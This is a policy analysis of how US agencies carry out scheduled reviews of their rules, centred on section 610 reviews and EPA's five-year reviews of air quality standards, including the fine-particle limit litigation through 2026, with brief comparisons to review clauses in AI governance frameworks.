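Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires agencies to review a rule within ten years if it has a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses or other small organisations. The Agricultural Marketing Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, completed 11 of these reviews between 2001 and 2006 and changed no rules as a result. In nine cases it explained that it had already modified the rules "numerous times" before the ten years were up. Its officials told GAO that the reviews had not revealed any issue they didn't already know about. The reviews therefore seem to have added nothing to the agency's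 existing process for updating its rules, although the officials had written the rules and were not neutral judges.

A review by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which combines the section 610 criteria with its own, did find a problem. The review covered a 1988 rule that let mechanical presses start automatically once a sensor detected that the danger zone was clear, but only if an approved outside body had validated the system. No outside body had ever sought approval, so companies weren't using the technology. The agency then tried to rewrite the requirement. A process that relies on complaints could miss a fault like this for years.

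The selection effect also doesn't excuse reviews that examined almost nothing. In one section 610 review in GAO's sample, the agency received no public comments and concluded from this that the rule needed no changes. It assessed none of the four other factors the law lists, such as new technology and overlap with other rules. People outside government told GAO they were rarely aware of agencies' reviews, so a lack of comments was very weak evidence that a rule worked.

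Many reviews probably never happened. Outside the Department of Transportation, the agencies in GAO's study reported only 51 section 610 reviews in six years. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* (2008) found that several agencies had consistently expected to issue dozens of qualifying rules a year but had published few if any notices of reviews. It attributed this partly to the agencies' freedom to decide which rules qualify. American Action Forum's *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews*, a think tank's analysis, adds that agencies face no consequences for skipping a review. California's AI law has a similar weakness because it sets no direct penalty for missing a framework review.

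The Department of Transportation couldn't work out whether amending a rule restarted the ten-year deadline for reviewing it. It solved the problem by putting all its rules on a ten-year review schedule, and it completed 406 reviews under that plan between 2001 and 2006. AI companies that amend their frameworks between annual reviews could face the same uncertainty, unless the review clause specifies which date the deadline is counted from.

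### How the Clean Air Act requires a review

EPA sets national limits for six common air pollutants. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required it to "complete a thorough review" of those limits and the science behind them by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, explained the procedure in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026):

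1. EPA staff assess the research on a pollutant's effects, which the law requires to reflect "the latest scientific knowledge".
2. An independent committee of experts reviews the science and the limits. Its recommendations are due about a year before EPA's own deadline.
3. The head of EPA, called the Administrator, decides whether to change the limit. If the decision differs from the committee's advice in any important respect, the Administrator must explain why.

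A limit must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and EPA can't consider the cost of meeting it. States, companies, and health and environmental groups can challenge the result in court. A decision to change nothing therefore produces a public record that opponents can challenge. The US state AI laws require less of a company that leaves its framework unchanged.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, reported that EPA had completed reviews for all six pollutants and changed many of the limits. The agency tightened some and relaxed others, as one would expect if it was following evidence instead of a fixed preference.

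The reviews also changed what EPA measured. It first limited all suspended particles, because early concern was about visible black smoke. Studies then showed that smaller particles had the strongest links to illness, so EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres and later added limits for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues wondered whether EPA would have redefined the problem as quickly without the required reviews. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, but the reviews at least forced EPA to keep asking whether it was limiting the right particles.

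### Late reviews and lawsuits

The table lists EPA's main decisions on particle pollution. The dates up to 2012 come from EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*, *History of PM Standards*, and *Fact Sheets and Additional Information Regarding 2012 Particulate Matter*, and from a 2006 EPA announcement.

| Year | Decision | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|
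| 1971 | First limits, on all suspended particles | – |
| 1987 | Limits on particles under 10 micrometres instead | 16 |
| 1997 | Limits on fine particles (under 2.5 micrometres) added | 10 |
| 2006 | Limits strengthened | 9 |
| 2012 | Annual fine-particle limit lowered to 12 | 6 |
| 2020 | All limits kept | 8 |
| 2024 | Annual fine-particle limit lowered to 9, off schedule | 3 |

Nine five-year deadlines had passed by the end of 2020, and EPA had completed five reviews. From 1987 to 2020 the reviews came 100 months apart on average, instead of 60. EPA based the 2020 decision partly on a scientific assessment from 2019, so the review lag was at least 11.6 months. With those figures:

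average wait = 100/2 + 11.6 = 61.6 months

If EPA had met its deadlines, the average would have been 41.6 months. Changes to the ozone limit were also slow. Legal Planet's *Evolving Air Quality Standards* (2023) lists changes in 1979, 1997, 2008 and 2015, with gaps of 18, 11 and 7 years. EPA may have reviewed the limit during those gaps without changing it.

Several reviews began only after someone sued EPA and a court ordered it to proceed, as McCray and colleagues note. The 2012 decision was partly a response to a court order and a consent agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality* (2015). EPA still ran late, but the lawsuits meant it couldn't ignore a deadline indefinitely. Section 610 requires less frequent reviews and covers far more rules, and without effective enforcement many agencies seem to have ignored it.

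EPA's slowness is partly defensible. McCray and colleagues suggest that an interval longer than five years might be adequate, given the pace of the science and the care the reviews take. EPA and the Federal Communications Commission similarly complained to GAO that the intervals of only a year or two for some of their reviews left too little time to gather data or see new effects. But research on air pollution builds up over many years, so this defence is weaker in a field where the evidence changes completely between reviews.

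### The fine-particle limit from 2020 to 2026

The annual limit on fine particles in air is a good test of whether evidence or politics drives revisions, because three administrations in a row took a position on it.

In December 2020, under President Trump, EPA finished a scheduled review and kept the limit at 12. The expert committee had split. As the D.C. Circuit recounts, members who supported the limit thought the link between fine particles and death or serious illness was still too uncertain, while others pointed to recent studies that had found such links in areas already below the limit. The Administrator preferred to consider the studies together, and he saw no strong case for lowering the limit because the average exposure across them was 13.5, which was above it. But an average can't show that lower levels are safe, and some studies had still found a link after excluding exposures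 above 12.

President Biden took office in January 2021 and ordered a review of the decision. In June, EPA announced it would reconsider the limit because the available evidence suggested it might not protect health. In May 2022, it published a supplement to the 2019 assessment, covering studies that appeared after that assessment's evidence cut-off. This time the committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. Most members recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and the rest between 10 and 11. EPA set the limit at 9 in March 2024.

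After Trump returned to office, EPA first told the D.C. Circuit that it would write a new rule. In November 2025 it instead asked the court to cancel the 2024 limit, which would have let the agency avoid the full procedure for changing a rule (see Vargas, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, 2026). The court refused on 26 June 2026 and upheld the limit of 9 micrograms per cubic meter.

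| | December 2020 | March 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Kept the limit at 12 | Lowered it to 9 | Asked a court to cancel the new limit |
| Scheduled | Yes | No | No |
| Reason given | Studies too uncertain to justify a change | The old limit did not protect health adequately | EPA had skipped a thorough review and ignored costs |
| Evidence cited | Assessment from 2019 | The same assessment and newer studies | Legal arguments instead of new health findings |
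| Duties | Unchanged | Tightened | Unchanged, because the court refused |

The change of administration clearly explains the timing of the 2024 revision. EPA began reconsidering the limit within six months of completing a full review, and the executive order came before EPA cited the new studies as a reason to act. If Trump had won in 2020, EPA would very probably have kept the limit at 12 until at least the next scheduled review.

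Evidence had more influence on the new limit itself. EPA had newer studies, and the court found that they and the older research adequately supported a limit of 9. The committee's unanimity is weaker evidence because the new Administrator had dismissed the previous members in 2021 and appointed a largely new panel. Part of the disagreement between the two administrations was about how to weigh studies that both had. The new research made a lower limit easier to justify, but it didn't require EPA to adopt one.

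The 2025 attempt to cancel the limit is the clearest case of an agency acting on politics without new evidence. EPA reversed its position on a rule it had defended in court a year earlier, citing procedure and cost. The attempt failed because the law required a public health reason for the limit, and the written record contained one.

The scheduled review of 2020, part of the five-year cycle, ended in "no change" but also supplied most of the scientific groundwork for the later tightening. EPA relied on the 2019 assessment again in 2024, so it only had to add the newer research, which it published in a supplement 11 months after reopening the question.

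### A dispute over the shortcut

In court, industry groups and several states argued that EPA must do a thorough review before any revision, even an off-cycle one. The states' Supreme Court petition, from the Kentucky Attorney General, describes the 2024 process as "an intentionally narrow review of a few limited studies". Their worry is reasonable, because an agency that can choose which studies to consider might pick those that support the result it wants.

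The D.C. Circuit answered that Congress required thoroughness only in the five-year reviews. It said that making EPA reassess everything before an off-cycle change would stop the agency from "responding promptly to changes in the relevant science". The judges pointed out that companies can use the public comment period to submit studies EPA has overlooked, and that EPA must still give good reasons for its decision.

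The court's reading fits the purpose of a review clause better, because a clause meant to keep rules up to date shouldn't make it harder to update them early. But a lawyer at the firm Bracewell (2026) noted that the current EPA could also use this shortcut to reopen the limit without a thorough review. The scheduled reviews are meant to correct an overly selective revision later, which they can do only if EPA carries them out. The next was due at the end of 2025, and EPA does not appear to have completed it.

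The lower limit has also had little practical effect so far, because states don't have to plan how to reduce pollution until EPA designates the areas that exceed it. ELR's *Alliance of Nurses for Healthy Environments v. Zeldin* (2026), a case summary, reports that EPA missed the alleged designation deadline of 7 February 2026, and that a judge ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that in October EPA told states how it would make the designations, but added that it did not think the standard should take effect. Industry groups have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*), as have the states, and no decision had appeared by mid-November. Even if the limit survives, the states' duties will start almost three years after EPA lowered it.

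### Why working programmes are rare

McCray and colleagues call the design behind the air standards "planned adaptation". A programme qualifies if it includes an advance commitment to re-examine a policy from scratch and a systematic effort to produce new evidence for the review. A review clause alone meets only the first condition. The first review under the EU's AI Act, for example, took its incidents mainly from a monitor that collects media reports.

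The researchers looked for US programmes that met both conditions. They found 32 candidates from a 1996 survey of agencies' reviews, government-wide initiatives and suggestions from officials and lawyers. They eliminated more than half because they couldn't confirm that the programmes had operated or had changed the substance of any rules. Six of the eliminated programmes were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. A few other programmes changed rules without gathering new evidence, and several gathered evidence without changing anything. For instance, the federal road safety agency published a series of studies on how its rules had worked, but its staff didn't know of any rule that had changed as a result.

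Five programmes remained:

| Programme | What prompts a new look | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality limits | Five-year deadline | EPA's scientific assessments and research funded for the reviews |
| Aviation safety | Accidents and near misses | Independent accident investigators |
| Drug safety | Signs of harm after approval | Reports of side effects, mostly from doctors |
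| Human nutrition standards | Once about every five years, now when funding allows | Panels of outside scientists |
| Animal nutrition standards | Now when funding allows | Panels of outside scientists |

In every programme, one body assessed the evidence and another decided what to do about it. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates air accidents but can't change the rules, which is the Federal Aviation Administration's job. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10s and critics alleged that the government had resisted the board's recommendations. The board has since made well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80% of them.

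Aviation safety also shows that planned adaptation can respond to events instead of following a set date. The board keeps investigators ready to review accidents when they happen. Several AI frameworks promise to respond to incidents, but a trigger clause is much less useful if nobody has the independence or staff to find out what went wrong.

Another advantage of dated reviews is that researchers and their funders know when someone will need the results. Congress gave EPA more money for research on particles than the agency had requested, and scientists planned a ten-year programme around the coming reviews. Once a rule looks permanent, few people have a reason to fund studies that test its assumptions.

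Regular reviews also depend on funding. A panel of scientists used to update US nutrition standards about every five years. The National Institutes of Health stopped providing core funding in 1995, and since then the panel has had to find sponsors for each review. The standards still change, but no longer on a regular timetable.

Outsiders usually had to impose these arrangements on agencies. Congress imposed the five-year air reviews on EPA, adding them as a late detail while reconciling two versions of the 1977 law. Agencies have understandable reasons to resist. Companies may hesitate to comply with a rule that could soon change, reversals can damage an agency's reputation, and reviewing old rules takes money from writing new ones. More surprisingly, neither industry nor its critics had campaigned much for planned adaptation. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a stable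 rule to a better one, and that public-interest groups fear having to fight better-funded opponents again at every review.

The survey is good evidence of what is feasible but weaker evidence of what causes success, because the researchers searched informally and didn't compare the five programmes with similar ones that lacked these features. They also considered the drug programme weak, since busy doctors had little incentive to report side effects. Interest in the idea has since spread to newer technologies. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) records a 2016 conference that discussed it for autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

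### Letting a rule expire instead

Many programmes in US farm law have sunset clauses, so Congress has to renew them about every five years. McCray and colleagues included this five-year cycle among their 32 candidates but not among the five that qualified. An expiry date can force Congress to decide whether to renew a programme, but it doesn't require anyone to study the programme first.

A sunset clause would have made the fine-particle limit of 9 micrograms per cubic meter much easier to remove. In 2025 EPA had to ask a court to cancel it, and the court refused. If air quality limits had expired at every five-year deadline, EPA could have removed this one at the end of that year by not renewing it, without giving a reason or disputing the health studies.
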